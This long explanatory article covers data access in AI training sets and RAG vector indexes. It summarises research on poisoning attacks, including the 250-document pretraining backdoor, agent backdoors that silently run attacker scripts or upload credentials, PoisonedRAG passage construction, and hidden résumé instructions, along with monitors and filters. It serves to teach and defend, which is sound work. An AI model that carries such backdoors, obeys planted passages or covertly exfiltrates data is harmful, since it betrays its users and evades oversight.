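# Who may create, alter or delete the data in AI training sets and vector indexes

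## How documents become training examples and searchable vectors

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set by training it on examples. Developers can train the model on documents, which changes the weights. They can also leave the weights unchanged and keep the documents in a separate searchable store. When somebody asks a question, software finds relevant passages in the store and gives them to the model with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

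Training sets and vector indexes both hold copies of files that somebody wrote, and the writer may never see those copies. Without breaking into the model, people who can add, change or delete the copies can change what the system tells everyone else, and people who can read them can learn what a company keeps in its files. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 135 works on attacks, defences and testing in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In their account, the central problem is that an attacker with influence over outside content can steer the answers without touching the model or the user's prompt.

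A made-up company travel policy can illustrate both routes. The policy is twelve pages long, and one sentence in it requires a director's approval for hotel rooms above €150 a night.

### The policy as a training example

Most companies fine-tune an existing model rather than train one from scratch. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a small, chosen set of examples.

Someone first has to select the travel policy. This may be an employee who nominates a folder, or the operator of a crawler, a program that automatically gathers any files or web pages it can open. Cleaning scripts then remove page numbers, repeated headers and duplicate copies. Next, a contractor, or often another language model, rewrites passages as training examples, typically a question with its answer, such as "Who has to approve a €180 room?" and "A director."

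During fine-tuning, software gives the model the question, measures how far the model's output is from the wanted answer, and shifts the weights to shrink the error. If w stands for all the weights, L for the error on this example and η for a small step size, one step is

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

where ∇L, the gradient, lists how fast the error would grow if each weight increased. The hotel example nudges a great many weights by tiny amounts. The next example starts from the nudged weights and nudges them again. After a few thousand steps nobody can open the model and find the €150 rule at some address inside it. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes two practical consequences: updating such knowledge is expensive, and its provenance (the record of where it came from) is difficult to trace.

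A company can also use the same files for both training and search. *Improving LLM-Powered EDA Assistants with RAFT* (2025) describes an assistant built this way for chip designers, who work with electronic design automation (EDA) software. For each training question, the developers search the company's documents for the best-matching passages, add them to the prompt with the question, and train the model to produce the right answer. A wrong passage in the document store could therefore influence the model's weights as well.

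### The policy as a set of vectors

The policy passes through more stages on the retrieval route. Xu and colleagues count six: the outside source, ingestion and indexing, retrieval and reranking, prompt assembly, answer generation, and delivery along with any later repair.

Ingestion software opens the policy, extracts the text and cuts it into chunks of perhaps a paragraph or two. *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (2026), which reports on an industrial deployment, explains that documents are split because search models generally match short passages on a single subject more reliably than whole documents. In that deployment, each chunk is labeled with metadata that includes at least its source article and its position in that article.

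Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, or vector. Vectors commonly have 1,024 or 1,536 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The database stores each vector with the chunk's text and labels.

When an employee asks whether a €180 room is all right, the same embedding model turns the question into a vector too, and the database looks for stored vectors that point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

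cos(q, x) = (q · x) / (|q| |x|)

Here q · x means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results, and the bars stand for a vector's length. The score is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A top-k search returns the k stored chunks with the highest scores. The software pastes the text of those chunks into the prompt from which the model generates its answer.

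Vectors with two numbers each are enough to show how this works. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the database holds chunk A at (0.9, 0.436) and chunk B at (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, up to rounding, so the similarity between the query q and a chunk x is q · x. This is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.436 = 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so a top-1 search returns A. Then somebody adds chunk C at (0.98, 0.199).

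| Chunk | Vector | Similarity to (1, 0) | Rank before C | Rank after C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.436) | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 2 | 3 |
| C | (0.98, 0.199) | 0.98 | – | 1 |

The search now returns C instead of A, so A no longer reaches the model. A and B haven't changed, so an administrator who compared them with last week's backup would find no difference. Raising k to 2 keeps A in the results but still displaces B, because the search returns C and A instead of A and B. Researchers have built working attacks that use planted passages to displace others in this way.

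Deleting a document can also change search results. If A is removed from the original pair, B comes first with a score of 0.6, even if B is about parking, because a plain top-k search returns the closest items in the index, however far they are from the query.

Alteration can be harder to spot, because the database ranks a chunk by its vector while the model reads its text. If someone changes €150 to €1,500 in the text of A but leaves the vector alone, A's score stays the same, and the database still returns the chunk for the same questions, now with the wrong figure.

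### How a search finds the closest vectors

Comparing the query with every stored vector works for three chunks but is far too slow for a hundred million. Most large systems therefore accept approximate results from a vector index, a data structure that quickly narrows the search to vectors near the query. Malkov and Yashunin introduced a very common one, the hierarchical navigable small world graph (HNSW), in *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (2016). *Three Algorithms for Merging Hierarchical Navigable Small World Graphs* (2025) lists PostgreSQL's vector extension, Oracle, Milvus and Weaviate among the databases that use HNSW.

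HNSW links each vector to some of its near neighbours and arranges the links in layers. Every vector is in the bottom layer, and a random draw decides how many higher layers it also belongs to. The odds fall exponentially with each layer, so the top layer holds only a few vectors, with long links between them. A search begins at a fixed entry point in the top layer. It compares the current vector's neighbours with the query, moves to the closest one, and repeats until no neighbour is closer to the query than the current vector. It then continues from that vector in the layer below, where the links are shorter.

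In the bottom layer the search becomes more thorough. It keeps a list of the best candidates so far, explores the neighbours of the closest unexplored one, and stops when every remaining candidate is further from the query than the worst entry on the list. It then returns the k best entries. Because the search looks at only a small part of the collection, it can miss a true nearest neighbour. Engineers report its quality as recall, the share of true nearest neighbours that it finds.

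To add a vector, the software uses the same walk to find its neighbours, links it to them in both directions and trims any neighbour's list of links that now exceeds the permitted maximum. Adding C in the worked example therefore leaves the content of A and B unchanged but may change their links. Searches also pass through vectors to reach others, so removing one can damage the paths that run through it. This is one reason databases often only mark an item as deleted at first and leave its data in storage.

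The layers in HNSW may be unnecessary. In *Down with the Hierarchy*, Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2024) compared HNSW with a flat version on 13 datasets of 1 million to 100 million vectors and found practically the same speed and recall. The flat version also used about 38% less peak memory during construction on two of the large datasets. They think a small number of heavily linked vectors, or hubs, serve the same purpose as the upper layers. Their evidence for hubs was clear with straight-line distance but much weaker with cosine distance, so this explanation is less certain for text search.

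### Who can create, read, alter and delete

A person or program can have permission to create, read, alter or delete a stored item. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes how companies typically assign these permissions by role, giving each role read and write access to certain documents or fields. The system first checks who is making a request (authentication) and then checks what that party may do (authorisation).

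Accounts cover only part of the matter, though, since plenty of people affect the items without having one. Arrangements differ from company to company, but the common pattern looks something like this:

| Who | Training route | Retrieval route |
|---|---|---|
| Author of a source | Creates and alters the text until someone collects it | The same, and later edits arrive when the software next reads the file |
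| Crawler operator | Chooses which files enter the collection | Chooses which files enter the collection |
| Data contractor | Reads source text; writes, relabels or drops examples | Usually has no part |
| Whoever runs the ingestion software | Cleans, filters and drops text | Creates, replaces and deletes chunks, vectors and labels |
| Database or storage administrator | All four powers over the example files, none over what a finished model has learned | All four powers over stored items |
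| User | Reads indirectly, through answers; creates examples if the developer trains on conversations | Reads indirectly, through answers; creates items by uploading files |
| AI agent (a model that can use tools and act over many steps) | Creates or alters files if its tools allow it | Reads by searching; may also write items, including its own memories |

It is easy to underrate how much control a document's author has over stored data. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software risks, gives an example in *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. A job applicant adds an instruction to a résumé, in white text on a white background, to recommend the candidate. The employer's software extracts the hidden text with the rest, and the model later follows the instruction. The applicant didn't need a database account because the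 application form was a write path, a route by which someone's content gets into the store.

Xu and colleagues found that research on such routes focuses more on attacks than on defences. Of the 64 papers in their collection mainly about attacks, 42 deal with content planted before any search takes place, while only 4 of the 56 papers mainly about defences address that stage. These counts don't measure how often attacks happen.

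Problems can arise without an attacker. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in RAG, points out that employees in many organisations have unrestricted access to all stored documents. An employee who changes a label by mistake can cause an important document to disappear from search results or appear in the wrong place. Others write personal details into files without realising that software will later index those files.

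### Why permissions stay behind

Suppose the travel policy has a confidential annex on executives' allowances, in a folder that only the personnel department can open. The ingestion software runs under an account that can open every folder, because it has to index them all. It reads the annex, splits it into chunks and writes them to a database with its own accounts. The folder's list of permitted readers isn't part of the text, so it isn't copied with it. Any employee whose question is similar enough to one of those chunks may then see that chunk in an answer.

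To prevent that, someone has to copy the permission across and make the search check it. The developers of the chip-design assistant attached an access group to each chunk at ingestion. When a user submits a query, the software looks up the user's group and filters out chunks assigned to other groups before any text goes into the prompt.

*Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes two other places to put the check: separate indexes for separate groups of readers, and gateways that enforce authorisation in front of the database. Like labels, both sit outside the vectors and work only while the authorisation information is available at search time. Some recent designs transform the vectors themselves, so that a query made under one policy matches only documents under the same policy.

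Other kinds of protection are a poor substitute for access control. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, modelled an insurer's document assistant with four layers of defence, and access control was the only layer that stopped unauthorised retrieval. Their model uses assumed detection rates, so it is more an illustration than a measurement, but the reasoning is hard to fault, because a filter for malicious wording would let through an ordinary question about allowances, whoever asks it. They also note that some systems cache finished answers to repeated questions. This copy is easy to forget, and it too needs to be divided by who may see what.

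Even an accurate copy of a permission goes out of date. If the personnel department removes a manager from the folder on Monday, but the software last synchronised group memberships on Friday, the manager can still search the annex.

When documents are used for training, there is nowhere to attach the label, because everyone who uses a fine-tuned model uses the same weights, whichever folders they can open. The chip-design developers tested whether their fine-tuned model could answer questions from what it had memorised, after removing every chunk of the relevant document from the prompt. A company that can't accept the risk of a model revealing restricted material this way has to keep restricted files out of the training set, or train separate models for separate groups.

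### Taking a bad item out again

If the €1,500 error got into both routes, an administrator can fix the index by deleting or correcting the chunk, and the next search no longer returns the wrong figure. Answers already sent stay wrong, and the cache needs clearing, but the model needs no repair. Easy revision was one of RAG's attractions from the start. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which gave the method its name, paired a trained model with a vector index of Wikipedia and showed that replacing the index updated what the system could answer.

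Deleting the bad training example from its file does not change a model that has already trained on it. An engineer can't subtract the example's contribution either, because every later training step started from weights that the example had already shifted. The dependable remedy is to go back to a version of the model from before the example and train again without it. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) describes the same problem in a wider family of designs that compress a body of text into trained components, where adding or revising a fact means retraining or rebuilding the component. Its own design keeps stable knowledge in such components and puts facts that may need changing in a separate store. A searchable store makes answers slower and prompts longer and takes up more storage, so developers have reasons to train on documents even when they know they may later want to remove some of them.

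### Where OWASP ranks these risks

OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its ten main risks for language-model applications on August 3. Data and model poisoning ranks fifth and vector and embedding weaknesses rank ninth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*; each was one place higher in the 2025 edition. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes carried 75% of the weight in the ranking and data from 6,639 recorded incidents carried 25%. The poisoning entry now also covers the subversion of fine-tuning.

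DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP also sorts the risks into three rings. Poisoning is in the outer ring, where attacks enter, and vector weaknesses are in the middle ring, where attacks spread and grow. The two categories overlap. SC Media's summary of the vector entry includes poisoned search results as well as stolen information and poor separation between customers, so a security team could reasonably file a planted chunk under either.

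## Poisoned documents in training and fine-tuning sets

A single wrong training example, such as the one with the €1,500 limit, has only a tiny effect on a model's weights. Earlier researchers generally assumed that an attacker would have to supply a sizable share of the training data, and that larger training sets were safer because they diluted the poison. They therefore modeled an attacker who controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%.

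Diluting poisoned documents with clean data does not help, at least against a simple attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used the same 250 documents to plant the same backdoor in models of very different sizes. A backdoor is a behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), Anthropic (an AI company) and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research institute).

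### The 250-document experiment

The main experiments concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text, much of it from the public web. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

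To make each poisoned document, the researchers copied up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary document, then added the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 tokens of random gibberish. A model trained on enough of these documents learns to write gibberish whenever it sees the trigger. This behavior is fairly harmless, but researchers can measure it during pretraining. They can't yet measure a backdoor that makes a model break its safety rules, because the model has no safety rules at that stage.

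To test each model, the team gave it 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p_t )

T is the number of tokens in the output, and p_t is the probability of token t given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 50 equally likely ones. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was already visibly breaking down.

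No model acquired a reliable backdoor from 100 poisoned documents, but models of every size did from 250. The perplexity figures below are approximate readings from the charts published with Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Model size | Training tokens | Share taken by 250 poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training | Documents needed if the share had to stay at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
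| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 | 5,400 |

The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens the smallest model was trained on and 0.00016% of the 260 billion for the largest. Those 250 documents were enough even for the largest model. If success depended on the share of poisoned tokens, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest model's share, or about 155,000 at the older assumption of 0.1%. The smallest model showed the weakest effect, although it had the least clean data per poisoned document. With 500 documents, the four model sizes finished close together, at rises of roughly 355 to 460.

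Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text they are trained on. The trigger also hardly ever occurs in clean text, which probably helps the attack because clean documents contain little that contradicts what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

They repeated the test with a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. This time they resumed training an existing open model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on predicted the attack's success, and their share mattered little.

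### The fine-tuning experiments

Fine-tuning sets are far smaller, and companies often buy or collect them from outsiders. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse otherwise. The training sets held harmless instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and an equal number of harmful questions with the trigger and a harmful answer. Increasing the harmless instructions from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to work. One model, trained with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96% of harmful requests that carried the trigger and with none that lacked it.

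The team got similar results when it fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. It needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the model switch to German in more than 80% of triggered tests, whether the fine-tuning set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

The word "near-constant" in the paper's title is accurate, because the number does creep up. For the Llama experiments, the team fitted this formula to the success rate, with n for the size of the training set and β for the number of poisoned examples:

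success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

According to the fitted formula, a success rate of 80% requires about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends much more on how the developer trains. With GPT-3.5-turbo, reducing the learning rate (the step size η in the earlier formula) to a sixteenth raised the number from 20 to 90. Poisoned examples worked best when the team scattered them through the set. When the team put them all at the end, they worked if there were about 100 or more, but failed if the learning rate had by then shrunk towards zero, as it does in many training schedules. When the team put them all at the start, they mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor. After 100,000 clean examples,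 its success rate was close to zero.

Training against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. The team further trained GPT-3.5-turbo models that had the German backdoor, using German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and with 100 or more its success rate fell below 30%. However, a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor wouldn't know which examples to write.

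### More harmful behaviours need more examples

Souly and colleagues tested a narrow set of backdoors, and they say it is unclear whether more complex ones, such as those that make an agent take harmful actions, need more data. They also did not put their pretrained models through the safety training that a commercial model gets. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether the pattern continues in much larger models.

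Studies from 2026 answer some of this, and on the whole they suggest that the figure of 250 is specific to the gibberish backdoor. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. Their backdoor makes the agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it. In one version, the trigger is any file path containing the word "anthropic", and such a path could easily occur on a targeted company's computers.

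When about 500,000 short poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the training data, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests, and in about half of all single tries. For the smallest agent, the 32-try figure was 13.1%. With only 250 poisoned documents, this attack failed in every run at all three agent sizes.

These documents were only about 200 tokens long, so 250 of them contain an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues used, and 2,500 of them, or some 500,000 tokens, make a fairer comparison. With a row of rare punctuation marks as the trigger, 2,500 documents made the 4-billion-parameter model produce the command for 1.4% of requests. With the same trigger, 50,000 documents led to 20.8% success in the 1.7-billion-parameter model but 0.8% in the larger one, which was trained on more clean text. Each of these figures comes from a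 single training run, and runs in this study varied a lot, so they are weak evidence that the number of documents needed is not constant across models. They are better evidence that making a model take a dangerous action requires well over 250 documents.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a clearer version of the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught a 4-billion-weight agent to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026, and to say nothing about it. Across 161 training runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. As Souly and colleagues had found, success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the set, but success was common from about 1,000. Clean data helped the attacker, because when poisoned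 examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often uploaded the credentials without the trigger, which anyone testing it would be likely to notice.

Sometimes, though, the share of poisoned examples matters rather than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a model a hidden fondness for something, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, by fine-tuning it on short answers from another model that had been instructed to love that thing. They found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. One plausible explanation is that every clean example works against a general attitude, while few affect the response to a rare trigger. If so, a large clean dataset gives some protection against slanted opinions but very little against backdoors.

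### Getting documents past selection

In the experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents into the training set themselves, but an outsider would have to publish them without knowing whether they would be included. Anthropic considers getting documents into the training set the main obstacle for an attacker, and points out that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer to hold more poisoned text.

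Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments left on other people's web pages. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. To avoid spamming real sites, they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with planted ones and ran the pages through the published filters of an open model. Some 3.4% of pages had comments. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for quality and language. Altogether:

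0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

So a comment aimed at a random page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set, and an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into it, which automated posting could do. An attacker who can tell in advance which pages take comments would need to try only about 6,300, because every attempt would go to a page that accepts them. But some sites block bots or require an account, and commercial developers may filter more strictly. The planted comments also averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them are much weaker than 250 of the long documents in the original experiment.

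Some developers now have a model rewrite web text before they train on it, which would make the gibberish backdoor especially hard to plant. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks, but about two-thirds of planted false claims kept their meaning.

Findings conflict on whether the effects of planted text survive later training. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on comments that favoured one company over its rival. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 19 percentage points, but ordinary fine-tuning reduced that increase to 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones. In contrast, Hu and colleagues found that their backdoor survived three further stages of clean training almost undiminished and was stronger in larger models. Graf and colleagues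 planted a general preference, while Hu and colleagues planted a rule tied to a trigger, which ordinary fine-tuning may never affect.

Hu and colleagues had far more success with poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a technical note, than with imitation chats that showed it being followed (92.7% against 3.2% for the largest model). Prose is also harder to filter.

### Who can write to a fine-tuning set

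Some people already publish corrupted text and images, hoping to spoil future models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that large developers' filtering makes this difficult, and that specialised systems in hospitals or banks are easier targets because they often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. Several groups can write to such datasets without access to the developer's computers.

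Contractors have the most direct way to poison training examples because they write or label them. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor's workforce, but that researchers have studied the practicalities of this less than those of poisoning the web. Since 50 to 90 poisoned examples are enough for some backdoors, one dishonest worker could insert a backdoor alone.

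Users can add to a training set when a developer trains on their conversations. Furukawa and Oprea (2026) showed in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* that a user can exploit this to recover some of other users' contributions. The attacker submits ordinary maths questions and adds to each one an extra exchange, in which someone asks for a question on that topic and the reply is the same question. A model trained on these pairs becomes more likely to repeat questions from its training set when asked for one. With 50 poisoned examples, the share of other users' questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% in one model.

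Attackers can also poison training data through ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack by an ordinary user who can only prompt the model and approve or disapprove of its answers. The user prompts the model until it produces the wanted falsehood, then approves that answer and disapproves of the others. When the developer trains on the ratings, the model changes for everyone. The researchers used this method to insert invented facts, fake financial news and a tendency to write insecure code. Users can also do damage unintentionally. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praised a model for an answer that broke its safety rules. A developer who treated all praise as a sign of quality would have trained the model to break them again.

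Public repositories let anyone upload datasets and finished models. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, along with poisoned training data that improves scores on it. Developers who want a good score have a reason to use that data. The attacker in *SilentCall* instead uploads a finished model, which users adopt because it does well on tests. An attacker may also take over a web page listed in a published dataset. Hashes can help with this problem.

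The last route is other models' outputs, which many developers use as training examples because they are cheap. Draganov and colleagues generated answers with Google's Gemma and removed every explicit reference to the subject it had been made to favour, yet OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still picked up the preference when trained on them. A developer could read the whole dataset and find only short, sensible replies.

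### Filtering before training

Most filters look for unusual examples, but an attacker can write poisoned examples that look ordinary. The *BenchDoor* study tested a standard filter that removes high-perplexity text, on the theory that triggers read oddly, but the poisoned inputs were more predictable than the clean ones. When set to discard no more than 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset, and none of those whose trigger was based on meaning.

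A second filter ranked examples by how badly a partly trained model predicted their outputs, and did worse than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.029 on one dataset and 0.000 on two others. These rankings were almost or entirely backwards, so removing the best-predicted examples would have worked well against this attack, but it is hard for a developer to know beforehand which end of the ranking to remove.

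Furukawa and Oprea tried a range of filters on their poisoned chats, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples that a filter catches with the share of flagged examples that are actually poisoned, and a perfect filter scores 1. Draganov and colleagues told a capable model exactly how their attack worked and what its target was, and had it remove suspicious examples. They also had a model paraphrase every answer in the set. None of the 11 defences they tried on the data reliably stopped the attack.

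Results are better for datasets that pair images with text. *TraceGuard* (2026) introduces a filter of the same name that caught at least 90% of the poisoned examples in each of 19 datasets, while the best older method averaged 46.9%. The filter also discarded some clean examples, a moderate share in most cases but 16.2% on one dataset. It is not yet known whether a similar method would do as well on plain text.

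A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents would help a lot if the constant-number result holds. It would leave 25 of 250, well below the 100 that failed in the original experiment. To get 250 through, the attacker would have to get ten times as many documents as far as the filter.

Removing duplicates works against an attacker who posts the same page a thousand times, but it is less useful when the poisoned documents differ. Each document in the original experiment had its own opening and gibberish, and Hu and colleagues varied theirs across thousands of topics and dozens of styles. Graf and colleagues tried removing duplicate documents, but this made no difference to the planted comments because each one was on a different page.

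Limits on contributors look more promising, provided they cap the number of examples each person can supply rather than the share. A cap of 1% of the data per person would permit 1,000 examples in a set of 100,000, more than ten times what the German backdoor required. A limit of ten examples per person would force the same attacker to use up to nine accounts, and the attacker in *SilentCall* at least 75. These figures are calculated, not tested, and they assume that the developer can tell people apart. On a free service where anyone can open accounts, an attacker could evade the limit by opening more of them unless the developer checks new accounts effectively.

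### Searching for triggers and testing the finished model

A developer can also look for backdoors after training, for example by trying strange words and watching for a sudden change in behaviour. This works only if the trigger is a strange word, and the date in *SilentCall* and the file paths used by Hu and colleagues are ordinary. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports on MetaBackdoor, an attack devised by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo that needs no trigger text. The backdoor switches on when the input exceeds a certain length, so a long conversation can set it off by itself. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant it. The researchers tried three existing defences, which either failed or caught the attack by accident. After substantial further training on clean data for an unrelated task, the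 backdoor still worked about 40% of the time.

Ordinary quality tests don't reveal poisoning, because poisoned models score about as well on them as clean ones. Audits designed to find poisoning do better. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit that looks for poisoning confined to a single task and names the task it suspects. It was tested on 108 poisoned Llama models and 108 poisoned Qwen models. At the recommended setting, it named the right task for 56 of the Llama models and the wrong one for 1. For the Qwen models, it was right 61 times and wrong 20 times. The detection rates are low partly because the attack had barely worked in many of the models. The audit wrongly flagged only 1 of 30 clean models in one group and 2 of 48 in another. Draganov and colleagues found that audits sometimes exposed their attack when filters had failed, though less often when the preference was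 hidden behind a trigger.

An agent's harmful actions can also be blocked, because software can check each action before it happens. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small, fast model screens every command and passes the most suspicious to a larger model, which uses the conversation to assess whether the user's request justifies the command. In a test on 10,007 commands, the monitor stopped every malicious upload and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate commands. All of the malicious commands were the same upload in different conversations, so the test is weak evidence of how the monitor would handle other attacks. The monitor doesn't need access to the training data or the weights, which most companies that use somebody else's model don't have.

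## Planted passages in a retrieval database

A poisoned passage in a vector index can change an answer as soon as somebody asks a question that retrieves it, whereas a poisoned training document has no effect until a developer trains a model on it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) planted five short passages for each targeted question in databases of millions of passages. In most of their main tests, the models gave the attacker's false answer to at least nine in ten of the targeted questions.

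The attacker chooses a question and a false answer in advance, such as "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook". The attacker can't read the database or query the model that writes the answers, but can add passages to the database.

### Two conditions and a passage in two parts

To work, a planted passage must meet two conditions. Under the retrieval condition, it must rank among the top k passages for the target question, because the model never sees the rest. Under the generation condition, the model must give the attacker's answer once the passage is in its prompt. Zou and colleagues test the generation condition with the passage as the model's only source, reasoning that a passage that works alone will probably also work beside others.

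A text that meets one condition can easily fail the other. Nothing is closer to a question than the question itself, but a copy of the question contains no answer. The researchers therefore build each passage P from two parts, joined end to end:

P = S + I

I is the false information. The attacker asks a language model (GPT-4 in the experiments) to write a passage of about 30 words that leads to the chosen answer. For the OpenAI question, GPT-4 produced a short news item about Cook joining the company in 2024. The attacker then has a model answer the question using only I as context, and asks for a new version if the model doesn't give the false answer. This took one to three attempts on average.

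S gets the passage retrieved. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever (the embedding model and search that find the passages) simply uses the target question, word for word. Some attackers do know the retriever, since many companies use a public embedding model. They can run it on their own computers and swap words in S to push the similarity score as high as possible:

S = the text S′ that maximises sim( f_Q(Q), f_T(S′ + I) )

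Here Q is the question, f_Q turns questions into vectors, f_T does the same for passages, and sim is the similarity score. The search takes about 26 seconds per passage. The resulting text can look odd, and one passage optimised for a question about the iPhone SE's release opened with "chanting when? someone doing se se come out sounded".

An appendix to an earlier version of the paper, *PoisonedRAG* (2024), tests the two parts separately. On one dataset, copies of the question alone took all five places in the search results but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The false information alone took 48% of the places and produced the false answer 69% of the time. Together they produced it 97% of the time. On another dataset, the false information was enough on its own, presumably because a text about the right subject was already close enough to the question.

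### What the attack achieved

The researchers used three standard collections of questions, each with its own database. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw on Wikipedia, and HotpotQA's questions often require facts from more than one article. MS-MARCO draws on web pages found through Bing. The researchers targeted 100 questions from each collection, planted five passages per question and retrieved the top five passages. The figures below are for Google's PaLM 2.

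| Dataset | Passages in the database | Correct answers without an attack | Top-5 places taken by planted passages (retriever unknown) | Attack success, retriever unknown | Attack success, retriever known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 89% | 91% | 90% |

Knowing the retriever made little difference to the attack's success, so keeping secret which embedding model is used is not much of a defence. The size of the database didn't prevent the attack either. Five planted passages are less than 0.0002% of even the smallest of the three databases, but they only have to compete with the few genuine passages that are close to the same question. In a further test with 21 million Wikipedia passages, the success rate was between 94% and 100% when the attacker didn't know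 the retriever.

The attack succeeded less often against an agent that planned its own searches, working on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions from the three datasets. When tested on 1,000 questions that the attacker hadn't targeted, the system retrieved a planted passage for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. An administrator who tested the system with a sample of ordinary questions would probably find nothing wrong.

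Zou and colleagues tried four defences, and none of them was adequate:

- Rewording the user's question before the search, so that it no longer matched the copy in the planted passage, lowered success from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.
- Filtering by perplexity failed because GPT-4 writes fluent text and the copied question is ordinary English. A threshold low enough to catch most planted passages also caught a large share of genuine ones.
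- Deleting exact duplicates changed nothing, since GPT-4 had worded each passage differently.
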